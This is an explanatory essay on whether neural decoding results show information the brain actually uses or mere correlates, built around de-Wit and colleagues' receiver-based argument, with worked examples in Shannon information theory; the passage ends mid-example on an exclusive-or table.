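# Whether neural measurements show information in the brain or only correlates of it

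## Brain recordings, decoding and Shannon information

Neural decoding means predicting, from a recording of brain activity, what a person or animal is seeing, remembering or about to do. Researchers usually do this with a classifier, a statistical procedure that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into categories. They often report a successful prediction as the discovery of a "neural representation". In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) objected that such results do not by themselves support that phrase.

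Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. In one experiment, each grating tilted at either 45° or 135°. A classifier identified the correct tilt from activity in early visual areas 96.1% of the time, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

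The figure of 96.1% is consistent with two interpretations. The brain may represent orientation in those areas, so that the activity there stands for the tilt and the rest of the brain relies on it. Or the activity may merely vary with the tilt, in which case a scientist with a classifier can use that variation whether or not anything in the brain does.

### What the recordings measure

Neurons signal to one another mainly by action potentials, or spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. In single-cell recording, an experimenter places a fine electrode beside a neuron, usually in an animal, and records each spike as it occurs. Hubel and Wiesel used this method to find cells that fire when an edge appears in front of the animal. These cells were in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The recordings are precise,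 but they cover only one cell at a time, or some hundreds with an array of electrodes, out of the millions in an area.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain, but it measures blood oxygenation, not neural activity itself. Active neurons use oxygen and release substances, such as nitric oxide, that widen nearby small vessels. The extra blood normally supplies more oxygen than the neurons use. Active tissue therefore ends up with more oxygenated blood, as *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* (2016) explains. Haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it is carrying oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

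The BOLD signal peaks some 4 to 5 seconds after the stimulus, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* (2013), by which time a neuron may have fired hundreds of spikes. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* (2012), a review, attributes the signal mainly to the input neurons receive at their synapses and less to the spikes they send out. A strong BOLD response in an area is therefore weak evidence about the signals that area sends out.

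fMRI divides the brain into boxes called voxels, typically a few millimetres on a side, and records one number for each voxel every second or two. De-Wit and colleagues give about 40,000 neurons for a 3 × 3 mm voxel in V1. Other published figures are far higher. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* (2024) uses a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for V1, so a 3 mm cube of grey matter would contain about 4 million. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* (2016) gives 1 to 2 million "neurons and other cells" per cubic millimetre. The first two estimates differ about a hundredfold, but even on the lower one, each number from the scanner combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

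Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the faint magnetic fields outside the head. Both follow brain activity on a scale of milliseconds, which fMRI cannot do. But de-Wit and colleagues note that the signals arise from the coordinated activity of millions of neurons. It is also hard to tell from EEG where in the brain a signal began, which is one reason researchers combine EEG with fMRI, the subject of the review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* (2022).

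### A decoding analysis, step by step

Most decoding studies use multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), which predicts from the pattern of activity across many measurement points rather than its average level. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) divides the procedure into measuring patterns, selecting some of them and classifying them. Kamitani and Tong's experiments illustrate each stage.

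In each trial of the main experiment, a grating flashed on and off for 16 seconds. The stripes changed position at random from flash to flash, so the brightness at any one point gave no clue to their tilt. The researchers shifted the fMRI data by 4 seconds to allow for the delay in the blood response, then averaged each voxel's signal over the trial to get one number per voxel.

Most voxels in the brain are irrelevant to gratings and add noise, so Kamitani and Tong selected which ones to use. They mapped each subject's visual areas, showed flickering dots in the part of the visual field where the gratings would appear, and kept the voxels that responded most. The 96.1% comes from 200 voxels in V1 and its neighbour V2 in each hemisphere.

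**Training.** A linear classifier multiplies each voxel's response by a weight and adds up the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + w₀

Here x₁ to x_d are the responses of the d voxels on one trial, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and w₀ is a constant. The classifier outputs 45° if g(x) is positive and 135° if it is negative. Training means finding weights that give g(x) the right sign on trials whose tilt the researcher already knows. Kamitani and Tong used a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups of trials.

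Weighting voxels separately can distinguish two gratings when averaging the voxels cannot. *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity* (Tong and Pratte, 2012) illustrates this for two voxels with a scatter of points divided by a slanting line. Suppose the voxels respond with 5 and 4, 8 and 7, and 2 and 1 on three trials with the first grating, and with 4 and 5, 7 and 8, and 1 and 2 on three trials with the second. Neither voxel alone separates the gratings well, because both responses rise and fall together from trial to trial. Their average doesn't separate the gratings at all, since it takes the same three values (4.5, 7.5 and 1.5) for each. But the first voxel's response minus the second's is always +1 for the first grating and −1 for the second, so weights of 1 and −1 classify every trial correctly.

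**Testing on held-out data.** A decoder's success on its training trials proves little when voxels outnumber trials, because a linear boundary can then nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. The eight-orientation version of the experiment used 400 voxels and had 160 to 192 trials per subject. Kamitani and Tong therefore trained the decoder on all the scanning runs but one, tested it on the remaining run, and repeated this until each run had served as the test. They held out whole runs because they had rescaled the voxel values within each run, so trials from the same run were not independent.

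**Comparing with chance.** With two equally frequent gratings, guessing is right 50% of the time. A score of 55% might be luck, so researchers test whether accuracy is consistently above 50% across subjects. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, for instance, subtracted 50% from each subject's accuracy and applied a standard rank test to the differences. If accuracy on data not used in training passes such a test, the property is decodable.

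Scores vary between experiments. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017) reports 74% for a pair of gratings, well above chance but well below Kamitani and Tong's figure. Kamitani and Tong also ran a useful control, in which they showed a separate grating in each half of the visual field. Each half feeds the opposite side of the brain. Using activity from one hemisphere, the classifier identified the tilt of the grating on the opposite side with 96.1% accuracy, but the tilt of the grating on the same side with only 54.9%. If the classifier had been picking up a global effect, such as eye movements that followed the stripes, both scores should have been high.

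Researchers restrict the decoder to weighted sums because a flexible enough nonlinear classifier could itself do the visual processing they meant to find in the brain. Tong and Pratte point out that such a classifier could find a cartoon face in the activity of the retina, though no cell in the human retina detects faces. Kamitani and Tong's linear decoder performed poorly when they gave it the pixels of the gratings instead of the scans, which suggests that the scans reflect nonlinear processing the visual system had already done. But linearity is a limit on the experimenter's tool, not evidence that any part of the brain adds up the same 200 voxels with the same weights. The studies that decode from brain activity alone take up the separate dispute over why orientation can be decoded at all from voxels this coarse.

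### Entropy and mutual information

Percent-correct scores are hard to compare between experiments because they depend on how many alternatives there were and how often each occurred. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit. The theory goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper about telegraphs, telephones and television. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The important point for him was that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages, each with some probability.

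The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all the values x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each. If one value is certain, the entropy is zero. For a given number of values, entropy is highest when all are equally likely. Two equally likely gratings give 1 bit, and eight equally likely orientations give 3 bits.

Knowing a second variable Y may reduce the uncertainty about X. What remains, on average, is the conditional entropy:

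H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

where p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together and p(x|y) is the probability of x once y is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Take a stimulus that tilts left or right with equal probability, and a neuron that matches it on 90% of trials: it fires on nine in ten right-tilted trials and stays silent on nine in ten left-tilted ones. Before anyone looks at the neuron, the uncertainty about the stimulus is 1 bit. Once an observer has seen the neuron fire, the probability of a right tilt is 0.9 and that of a left tilt 0.1, and after silence the two are reversed. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

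H(X|Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

and so the neuron and the stimulus share 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A 90% match is worth only a little more than half of the full bit.

The same arithmetic converts decoding accuracy to bits, provided that the two gratings are equally frequent and the errors fall evenly on both. An accuracy of 74% comes to about 0.17 bits and one of 96.1% to about 0.76. These values are lower bounds on the information in the recorded activity, because a classifier's answer cannot share more information with the stimulus than the activity it was computed from, and a better classifier might extract more from the same scan. Converting to bits also reveals when high accuracy reflects no information about the stimulus. If nine gratings in ten tilted right, a classifier that ignored the scan and always answered "right" would score 90% and share zero bits with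 the stimulus.

Mutual information is symmetrical, meaning that the neuron carries as much information about the stimulus as the stimulus carries about the neuron, so the value by itself doesn't show what causes what. It also depends only on the joint probabilities of the two variables. If a surgeon cut every fibre leading out of the neuron in the gratings example, and it went on firing as before, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits.

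### Transmitter, channel and receiver

Shannon defined these quantities as part of a description of a whole communication system, which has five parts in a row:

source → transmitter → channel → receiver → destination

In telegraphy, the source is a person with a message in letters. The transmitter turns the letters into dots and dashes, and the channel is the wire, where noise may corrupt the signal. The receiver usually reverses the transmitter's operation to recover the letters, and the destination is the person they were meant for. An engineer who builds such a system knows in advance what will receive the signal and how the receiver will decode it.

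Nobody designed the brain with a labelled source and receiver, so neuroscientists have to work out what plays each role. A receiver here is anything that takes in a signal and behaves differently depending on it. In the grating experiment, we can treat the stimulus as the source. The receiver might be another brain area or the researcher using the classifier, and de-Wit and colleagues base their objection on this difference.

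### Correlates and representations

The two readings of the grating result correspond to the terms *correlate* and *representation*. A correlate is a measured signal that varies with a stimulus, a thought or a choice, whether or not anything in the system uses it. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and plays its role in the system because it carries that information. Ritchie and colleagues use much the same notion of representation, which they describe as lightweight. It does not require that the state resemble what it represents or that the person be conscious of it.

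Kamitani and Tong's 96.1% is strong evidence of a correlate of orientation in V1 and V2. Calling that activity a representation adds a claim about its effects elsewhere in the brain, which other measurements would have to test. A car with cruise control has both kinds of signal. The speed sensor's output varies with speed, and the controller uses that output to adjust the throttle. Tyre noise also varies with speed, and an engineer with a microphone and a classifier could probably recover the speed from it quite accurately, but no part of the car responds to the noise.

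## De-Wit and colleagues' argument about who receives the signal

An engineer can find out which of the car's signals matters by following the wire from the speed sensor to the controller. De-Wit and colleagues think that neuroscientists have mostly skipped the equivalent step. Their paper argues through examples, but the reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. All measurement is indirect. Scientists get from a recording to a claim about the brain by inference, and the inference depends on assumptions about how the brain works.
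2. A physical signal is information only relative to a receiver that can decode it.
3. Most neuroimaging studies put the experimenter in the receiver's place, so they show what a researcher can read from the signal.
4. The rest of the brain is a different receiver, with different inputs, and it may respond to different features of the signal.

Successful decoding shows only what could be read from a signal (*potential information*), not what the brain does read from it (*actual information*).

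De-Wit and colleagues call the two points of view *experimenter-as-receiver* and *cortex-as-receiver*. They illustrate their opening premise with an example from physics. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory fired helium nuclei at gold foil, and a small proportion bounced off course. Nobody saw an atomic nucleus, but Rutherford inferred from the result that each gold atom has a tiny core. That inference is now so secure that the experiment looks like a direct observation. De-Wit and colleagues want neuroscientists to state the corresponding inference for information, since electrodes and scanners register only voltages, magnetic fields and blood oxygen.

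### Thermostats and encrypted messages

The argument depends mostly on the premise about receivers, which the paper supports with two artificial systems. One is a simple thermostat, in which a temperature gauge is the transmitter, a wire is the channel and a heater is the receiver. De-Wit and colleagues describe three ways to build the heater. It might run for as long as current flows in the wire, switch between on and off each time a current passes, or ignore a steady current and respond only to the precise timing of pulses.

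Suppose someone clips a meter to the wire and records one pulse. With the first heater, the room gets a brief burst of warmth. With the switching heater, the same pulse starts or stops the heating, depending on whether the heater was already on. With the timing-sensitive heater, the effect depends on when the other pulses came. A better meter would not help, because the missing information is about how the heater responds. Someone can therefore have a complete record of a signal without knowing its effect. The record can still be informative, since an observer who knew how the gauge worked could use the current to estimate the temperature.

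The encryption example goes further, because here the signal on its own really is uninformative. The sender and the recipient share a random key in advance, and the sender multiplies each symbol of the message by the matching symbol of the key. This works if the symbols are +1 and −1:

message: +1 −1 −1 +1
key: −1 −1 +1 +1
transmitted: −1 +1 −1 +1

The recipient multiplies the transmitted symbols by the key to recover the message. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message, because each transmitted symbol is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the message was. If M is a message symbol that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, K is the key symbol and C is the transmitted symbol, then I(M; C) = 0 bits and I(M; C, K) = 1 bit.

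De-Wit and colleagues conclude that there is no objective information, because a signal is always subject to interpretation by a receiver. Their example supports only the weaker claim that how much a receiver can extract from a signal depends on what the receiver already has. The recipient has the key and the eavesdropper doesn't, so the recipient can extract more about the message from the same transmitted symbols. But both amounts follow from the joint probabilities of the message, the key and the symbols, and the recipient and the eavesdropper could agree on them.

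That modest version is enough for the argument about brains. A second brain area's current state may act as something like a key, so that activity which looks like noise to a classifier has a definite effect there. The experimenter also has a key, the labels on the training trials, that no area of the cortex receives.

### Edge detectors in V1 and what V2 can sample

Textbooks often describe Hubel and Wiesel's V1 cells as edge detectors. De-Wit and colleagues raise two doubts about this. One is whether the firing of a single cell is the signal at all, since other brain areas might respond instead to the pattern across many cells, the timing of the first wave of spikes, the phase of ongoing activity, synchrony across a population, or some combination of these.

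The other doubt is about what the signal represents. Jan Koenderink has asked what an edge is if the only definition available is whatever V1 cells respond to. He suggests that the cells may be filters whose responses sometimes resemble edge detection. Bruno Olshausen and David Field treat the same responses as an efficient way to encode natural images. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard studied "end-stopped" cells, which respond less to a long line than to a short one. On their account, the cell signals an error when higher areas predicted that the line would continue and it did not. David Alexander, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Cees van Leeuwen have argued that the classic edge response arises partly because laboratory displays lack the context that usually surrounds an edge.

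The recordings are compatible with all these accounts, so they cannot be used to decide between them. The single cell's firing rate is still relevant. De-Wit and colleagues acknowledge that individual neurons sometimes predict an animal's choices very well. They praise William Newsome, Kenneth Britten and Anthony Movshon for titling their 1989 report of such cells "Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision" rather than claiming a representation.

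To get beyond correlates, De-Wit and colleagues use anatomy to identify which areas could receive a signal. V1 sends its output to a small number of visual areas, so V2 and the motion-sensitive area MT are plausible receivers, while the motor cortex, which moves the finger that presses the button, probably is not. They then ask whether the firing of a V1 neuron ever causes activity in V2. The signal is the pattern of activity across V1 neurons if this happens only when certain other V1 neurons are also active, and the timing of the firing if it happens only at precise moments.

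Anatomy also creates a problem for decoding from fMRI. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene in which a stimulus can change its firing. A V2 neuron has a fairly small receptive field and takes its V1 input from a correspondingly small region of V1. Kamitani and Tong's decoder, by contrast, computed a weighted sum over 200 voxels in each hemisphere, spread over the cortex that responds to the whole grating. No single V2 neuron receives all of those inputs, so none can compute that sum. De-Wit and colleagues therefore question whether any receiver in V2 could combine the inputs that make the decoding succeed.

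They allow that areas further along, where receptive fields are larger, might sample across V1. The form of the classifier makes this easier than it sounds, because a weighted sum splits into parts:

g(x) = (sum over patch A) + (sum over patch B) + … + w₀

If some V2 neurons computed the sum for patch A and others the sum for patch B, a later neuron could add the results. But the V2 neurons would have to pass on their partial sums without much distortion, and real neurons distort them because they fire only when their input exceeds a threshold. More simply, a V2 neuron might get the tilt from its own patch of V1, since a large grating has the same tilt everywhere. It receives spikes from individual cells in that patch, not a blurred average over a voxel. The sampling argument therefore shows that V2 doesn't use the classifier's method, but leaves open whether V2 gets the tilt in some other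 way.

### Intact maps in people with impaired vision

Neurons that respond to neighbouring points on the retina sit next to each other in V1, V2, V3 and several higher areas. Researchers call this arrangement a retinotopic map, and they can use fMRI to find which part of the cortex corresponds to which part of the scene.

De-Wit and colleagues ask how the rest of the brain could use the layout. A neuron in another area receives spikes through its synapses, and nothing about a spike shows where on the cortical surface it began. If a surgeon could swap two V1 neurons while keeping all their connections intact, nothing downstream would change, but the experimenter's map would now contain an error. Many researchers think that maps exist because they keep the wiring short, which would mean that the layout helps the brain to communicate but is not part of the signal.

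This is the paper's clearest case of something that an outside observer can use but neurons cannot. But it concerns only the cells' positions. Their activity might still be how the brain keeps track of where things are, and on that question the paper discusses people whose maps look normal but who have abnormal vision.

DF is a woman who suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. According to *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, it damaged the lateral occipital cortex, a region important for recognising shapes, on both sides of her brain but left V1 largely intact. Researchers could reconstruct retinotopic maps in her V1, yet she is bad at judging where objects lie relative to one another. Schenk (2006), in *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F*, found that in both perceptual tasks and tasks that involved movement, she failed when the task required positions relative to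 an object and succeeded when it required positions relative to her own hand. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that she still adjusts her grip to the shape of an object as she reaches for it.

DF's brain still uses spatial signals for some purposes and not others, which fits the idea that a signal's value depends on its receiver. But we can infer little about healthy brains from her case. Her damage lies downstream of V1, so her deficits are not evidence that V1's signals lack information.

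The paper's more dramatic patient, AG, appears to be the woman called CW in *Unexplained Progressive Visual Field Loss in the Presence of Normal Retinotopic Maps* (Moutsiana, Soliman and colleagues, 2018). Surgeons removed her left eye when she was eight because of a tumour. At 42 she noticed that she could not see the lower half of the scene when she went down stairs. Over eight years of testing, the loss spread clockwise until she could see only a wedge in the upper right. Her retina, the electrical responses of her visual cortex and her structural brain scans were normal.

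The researchers showed her a rippling pattern at 32 positions and asked whether anything was there. She answered correctly in the upper right quadrant and said "absent" everywhere else, even when the pattern stayed on for nine seconds. They also asked her to guess whether a striped patch was vertical or horizontal. In three sessions she got 100%, 83% and 95% right where she could see, and 63%, 57% and 43% in the opposite quadrant. The ripple pattern nevertheless produced qualitatively normal maps in V1, V2 and V3, including in the regions that serve the blind part of her visual field. When the researchers left the stimulus in that part of the field out of their analysis, the maps became disorganized. So the cortex was responding to patterns that she said she could not see.

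An experimenter could thus locate a stimulus from her scans better than she could locate it herself. The case is weakened, however, by her responses in three of the regions that serve the blind field, all in V2 and V3, which were clearly weaker than those of the control participants. Moutsiana and colleagues also cannot rule out a psychological origin for the loss until someone finds a physical cause, though they think a psychological origin highly unlikely. They suspect that the cause lies in higher visual areas, partly because the loss crossed the vertical midline of the visual field, and loss from damage to early visual cortex normally does not.

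The paper's last group is people with amblyopia, or "lazy eye". They often have poor spatial perception through the weaker eye, although researchers can chart intact maps with stimuli shown to that eye. *Strabismus and amblyopia disrupt spatial perception* (Schluppeck, Arnoldussen and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The researchers used a high-field scanner on 12 people whose amblyopia came with a squint and on 9 controls. The amblyopic group saw larger distortions, but the layout of V1 was largely the same in both groups. Szinte, Lascombes and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping cortical reorganization in amblyopia beyond V1 using ultra-high field fMRI*, are more cautious. They call earlier measurements of V1 in amblyopia inconclusive and are reanalysing the same scans to look for changes in V2, V3 and beyond.

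If the maps are as normal as they look, these patients show that a readable map in early visual cortex is not enough for seeing where things are. But patients with damage or dysfunction elsewhere cannot show whether healthy people depend on the activity in that map.

### Averaged EEG responses

Single EEG trials are noisy, so researchers usually present a stimulus many times and average the recordings, aligned to when the stimulus appeared. The average, called an event-related potential (ERP), is a curve with peaks at typical delays after the stimulus. Many studies treat these peaks as stages of processing at fixed places in the brain.

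De-Wit and colleagues offer a different explanation for some of the later peaks. On single trials the activity may consist of waves that travel across the cortex, in different directions on different trials. A little trigonometry shows what averaging would do to them. Let x be the position on the cortex and t the time, with k and ω setting the wave's length and frequency. On half the trials the wave moves to the right, cos(kx − ωt), and on the other half to the left, cos(kx + ωt). The average is

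½[cos(kx − ωt) + cos(kx + ωt)] = cos(kx) cos(ωt)

which is a standing wave. It rises and falls at fixed places and stays at zero at others, although on every single trial the activity swept across all of them. Someone who saw only the average would report stationary sources that existed on no trial.

The participant's brain has to respond on each trial and has no access to an average that the experimenter computes afterwards. Averaging may also discard signals that the brain uses. In 1996, Amos Arieli and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that the activity just before a response predicted the response on that trial far better than the trial average did. Averaging would have treated that earlier activity as background noise.

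The ERP example shows that a reliable, repeatable measurement can be a product of the analysis. It is less certain whether ERPs are such products. The paper's evidence for travelling waves comes largely from Alexander's own work, and the authors say they do not aim to settle whether the cortex uses waves, static patterns or both. Also, if every trial contains the same response plus random noise, averaging recovers that response.

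It is also unclear whether the fields that EEG and MEG detect affect neurons at all. They might be a by-product, like steam from a factory, that contributes nothing to the brain's work. De-Wit and colleagues leave this question open too, citing experiments on brain tissue in a dish in which electric fields like those the brain generates influenced the firing of neurons.

### What the authors concede

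Their argument also limits what researchers can conclude when decoding fails. If a classifier cannot find a distinction in an area, the area may still carry it in a form that fMRI misses. Dwight Kravitz, Cynthia Peng and Chris Baker could decode the spatial layout of scenes, but not their category, from the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to places. They concluded that the area represents layout and not category. De-Wit and colleagues reply that a few neurons scattered through the area might respond to category without detectably changing any voxel's average response. Julien Dubois and colleagues found a similar case with faces. They could not decode a face's identity from fMRI in a region of the monkey brain where individual neurons fired differently to different faces.

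De-Wit and colleagues admit that Shannon's chain of transmitter, channel and receiver is an imperfect model of the brain. The chain runs in one direction, while visual areas send signals both forward and back. If higher areas send down predictions and lower ones return only the errors, each area is both a transmitter and a receiver. Calling the world a transmitter is also odd. A person sees a cup as one object, but the light from the cup doesn't mark its boundary, so perception may create information instead of passing it on. In *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?*, De-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues (2019) later clarified that they blame the assumptions about receiver and channel, not the theory itself.

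De-Wit and colleagues concede that their paper may look like an attack on a straw man. Many researchers would say that neuroimaging obviously doesn't measure information directly, and that "neural representation" is only shorthand. De-Wit and colleagues answer that shorthand needs a definition that authors can cite, especially now that lawyers and economists have begun to use brain scans. They also quote two publications from 2014. An article by Robbe Goris, Movshon and Eero Simoncelli begins, "Neurons transmit information with sequences of action potentials". A review by James Haxby, Andrew Connolly and Swaroop Guntupalli begins, "Information is encoded in patterns of neural activity". Neither sentence comes with a reference, and other scientists dispute both. Some think the timing of the first spike may be enough to convey information, and others think a single neuron may be enough.

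These quotations are weaker support than de-Wit and colleagues need. Both show that neuroscientists take a particular channel for granted, but neither contains the inference that de-Wit and colleagues object to, from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it". The study of the parahippocampal place area is a better reply to the charge, because its researchers inferred what the area represents from what their classifier could and could not do.

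### Earlier reader-centred views

The idea of defining a signal by its effects predates the 2016 paper. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson described information as a difference that makes a difference, and de-Wit and colleagues extend the phrase to "a difference that makes a difference to a receiver".

Buzsáki (2010), in *Neural syntax*, had already applied the idea to neurons. The paper is about the cell assembly, a group of neurons that fire together and, according to Donald Hebb's 1949 hypothesis, stand for one thing in the mind. Researchers usually look for assemblies by presenting stimuli and seeing which neurons respond together. Buzsáki objected that "together" has no meaning without a limit on how far apart in time two spikes can be. He proposed basing that limit on how downstream neurons respond to their inputs. A neuron adds up the inputs that arrive within a short window, about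 10 to 30 milliseconds for the main cells of the waking cortex, and fires if the total is high enough. An assembly is then any set of neurons that makes such a "reader" fire within its window. The neurons in an assembly need not connect to one another, and two sets that have the same effect on a reader are equivalent for that reader.

Buzsáki uses "reader" to mean any mechanism that combines inputs and produces an output, which can be as simple as a single spike. The reader doesn't have to be an inner observer who interprets the activity. His view is stricter than de-Wit and colleagues' in one respect, because he holds that the reader determines both what the unit of activity is and whether it counts as information.

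For years the proposal had little experimental support. Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala of four rats during sleep. They found 347 pairs in which a prefrontal group fired together and an amygdala neuron followed 10 to 30 milliseconds later, more reliably than expected by chance, and 502 pairs in the opposite direction. The followers responded more when two members of a group each fired once than when one member fired twice, if the spikes came within about 25 milliseconds of each other. A neuron that only counted spikes would have responded equally to both. The researchers did not silence any group to see whether its follower stopped firing too, and they explain that current tools cannot do this selectively enough.

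### A claim about words and a claim about evidence

De-Wit and colleagues argue that successfully decoding a signal does not show that the brain uses it. They also argue that researchers should not call a signal information, a code or a representation until they know that the brain uses it. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

There are fair reasons to reject the claim about the word "information". Mutual information depends only on joint probabilities, and it is debatable whether Shannon's theory requires a receiver. Someone who takes the formula at face value can correctly say that V1 carries information about tilt. De-Wit and colleagues reply that loose vocabulary does harm, because calling a signal "information" distracts scientists from finding out whether anything receives it. The paper supports this claim about scientists' behavior only with examples.

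The claim about evidence holds even if one rejects the vocabulary. A classifier would get the same score from the same V1 activity whether or not V2 responded to it, just as the neuron in the gratings example kept its mutual information after a surgeon cut its outgoing fibres.

The paper's argument depends on its claim that decoding a signal does not establish that the brain uses it. If decoding did establish use, researchers could still follow the rule about words, but the rule would exclude nothing because every decodable signal would qualify.

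Its strength depends on how one states it. That decoding does not *prove* use is hard to deny. That decoding is *no evidence* of use would be too strong, and the authors do not say it. In terms of odds:

odds of use after decoding = odds before × P(decodable | used) / P(decodable | unused)

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers can decode 90% of the patterns the brain uses and 60% of those it doesn't. Decoding a pattern then multiplies the odds that the brain uses it by 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. The maps and the ERPs suggest that patterns researchers can decode but the brain doesn't use may be common, which would push the multiplier towards 1.

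fMRI adds a complication, because nobody supposes that neurons in V2 read the oxygen level of the blood in V1. Taken literally, the demand for a receiver would disqualify every BOLD result in advance. De-Wit and colleagues avoid this by accepting recordings that are markers of underlying differences which the brain could decode. An fMRI researcher who wants to claim a representation then has to establish which neural activity the voxel pattern reflects, and also that something downstream responds to that activity.

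De-Wit and colleagues exempt lie detection and tests of awareness in coma patients from this requirement, because the experimenter is the intended receiver. The Psychonomic Society's *Opening the black box within the black box*, a post about the paper, suggests that for some research questions it is enough to know that the brain distinguished two kinds of input. A decoder can show only that the recorded area responded differently to the two, which is a slightly weaker claim. To find out whether the difference had any effect, de-Wit and colleagues recommend comparing the decoder's mistakes with the participant's, as Mark Williams and colleagues did in 2007, and recording from a sending and a receiving area at the same time, as Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues did in 2014.

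## What makes a correlation into information that the system uses

De-Wit and colleagues appeal to Shannon, whose diagram of a communication system includes a receiver. But the most serious theoretical objection to their argument comes from Shannon's own definitions. His formula for mutual information has no term for the receiver and depends only on joint probabilities, so the value is the same whether or not anything responds to the neuron.

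De-Wit and colleagues write that Shannon's measure of information over a channel depended on a receiver, which is true only in a weak sense. Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the largest mutual information its input and output can share, and proved that a suitable receiver could recover messages sent at any rate below capacity with as few errors as one likes. But a channel has the same capacity whether or not a receiver is present.

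Other writers include the receiver in the definition of information. In *The concepts of representation and information in explanatory theories of human behavior*, Ramos (2014) holds that a stimulus that changes nothing in the receiver is not information. His example is a dark cave where bats learn a great deal from their ultrasonic calls and echoes, while a person hears nothing. A statistician could accept the example and still say that the echoes carry information about the cave regardless of who is listening.

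The better reply to the objection is that neuroscientists want to know what information the brain uses, and mutual information does not measure use. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate this with a person deciding whether to eat an apple. One brain area responds to the apple's ripeness and drives the decision. Some of its activity spills over into a second area that has no role in the task. The second area's activity then carries information about both the ripeness and the decision, although it affects neither. Recording both areas might reveal that the second has no role, because its activity would add nothing to a prediction made from the first area. But Pohl and colleagues point out that observation alone cannot rule out that an unrecorded area drives the decision.

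### Decoding from the retina

Shannon's theory also gives a reason not to be impressed by the mere presence of information. Suppose that a stimulus S affects an early stage of processing X, that X affects a later stage Z, and that nothing about S reaches Z by another route. The *data processing inequality* then holds:

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X)

The proof takes two lines. The information that X and Z jointly carry about S can be split in two ways:

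I(S; X, Z) = I(S; X) + I(S; Z | X)
I(S; X, Z) = I(S; Z) + I(S; X | Z)

The term I(S; Z | X) is the information Z adds about the stimulus S once X is known. It is zero because Z depends on S only through X. The term I(S; X | Z) cannot be negative, so I(S; X) is at least I(S; Z).

The neuron that matched a grating's tilt on 90% of trials shared 0.53 bits of information with the tilt. If a second neuron copies the first correctly 90% of the time, it matches the tilt on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of trials and shares only 0.32 bits with it. No further processing of the second neuron's output can recover the difference.

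Anything the cortex works out about a scene from light was already present in the retina's output. If a feature can be decoded at a late stage of visual processing, a powerful enough decoder could also find it at every earlier stage, so decoding it at the late stage doesn't indicate where the brain recognises it. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes this problem, which neuroscientists sometimes call "decoding from the retina".

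Brains may not exactly meet the inequality's condition. Ivanova and colleagues say only that perceptual areas potentially form a chain of this kind. For example, someone who remembers leaving a cup behind the kettle has information about the cup that her retina is not supplying. But memory doesn't make the experimenter's problem any easier, because the experimenter then has to work out whether a decodable signal came from the eyes or elsewhere.

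If information about the scene can only shrink on its way from the retina, later areas must be contributing something else. Pohl and colleagues define two ratios that separate what is lost from what is gained, with s for the feature and r for the neural response:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. Suppose a picture shows a face half the time and a house half the time, so that its category is worth 1 bit. The retina's output might vary by a million bits, nearly all of it due to lighting, position and detail, and still determine the category. Its sensitivity to category would then be 1 and its specificity one in a million. If a later area's activity varies by only 2 bits, of which 0.9 concern the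 category, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.45. The later area carries slightly less information about the category, but in a form that is far easier to use.

### Two neurons and a mismatch

An example shows how much the form can matter. Two neurons, A and B, each fire on a random half of trials, independently of each other. The stimulus tilts right when exactly one of them fires and left otherwise, a relation called *exclusive-or*.

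| A | B | Stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | left |
| silent | fires | right |
| fires | silent | right |
| fires | fires | left |

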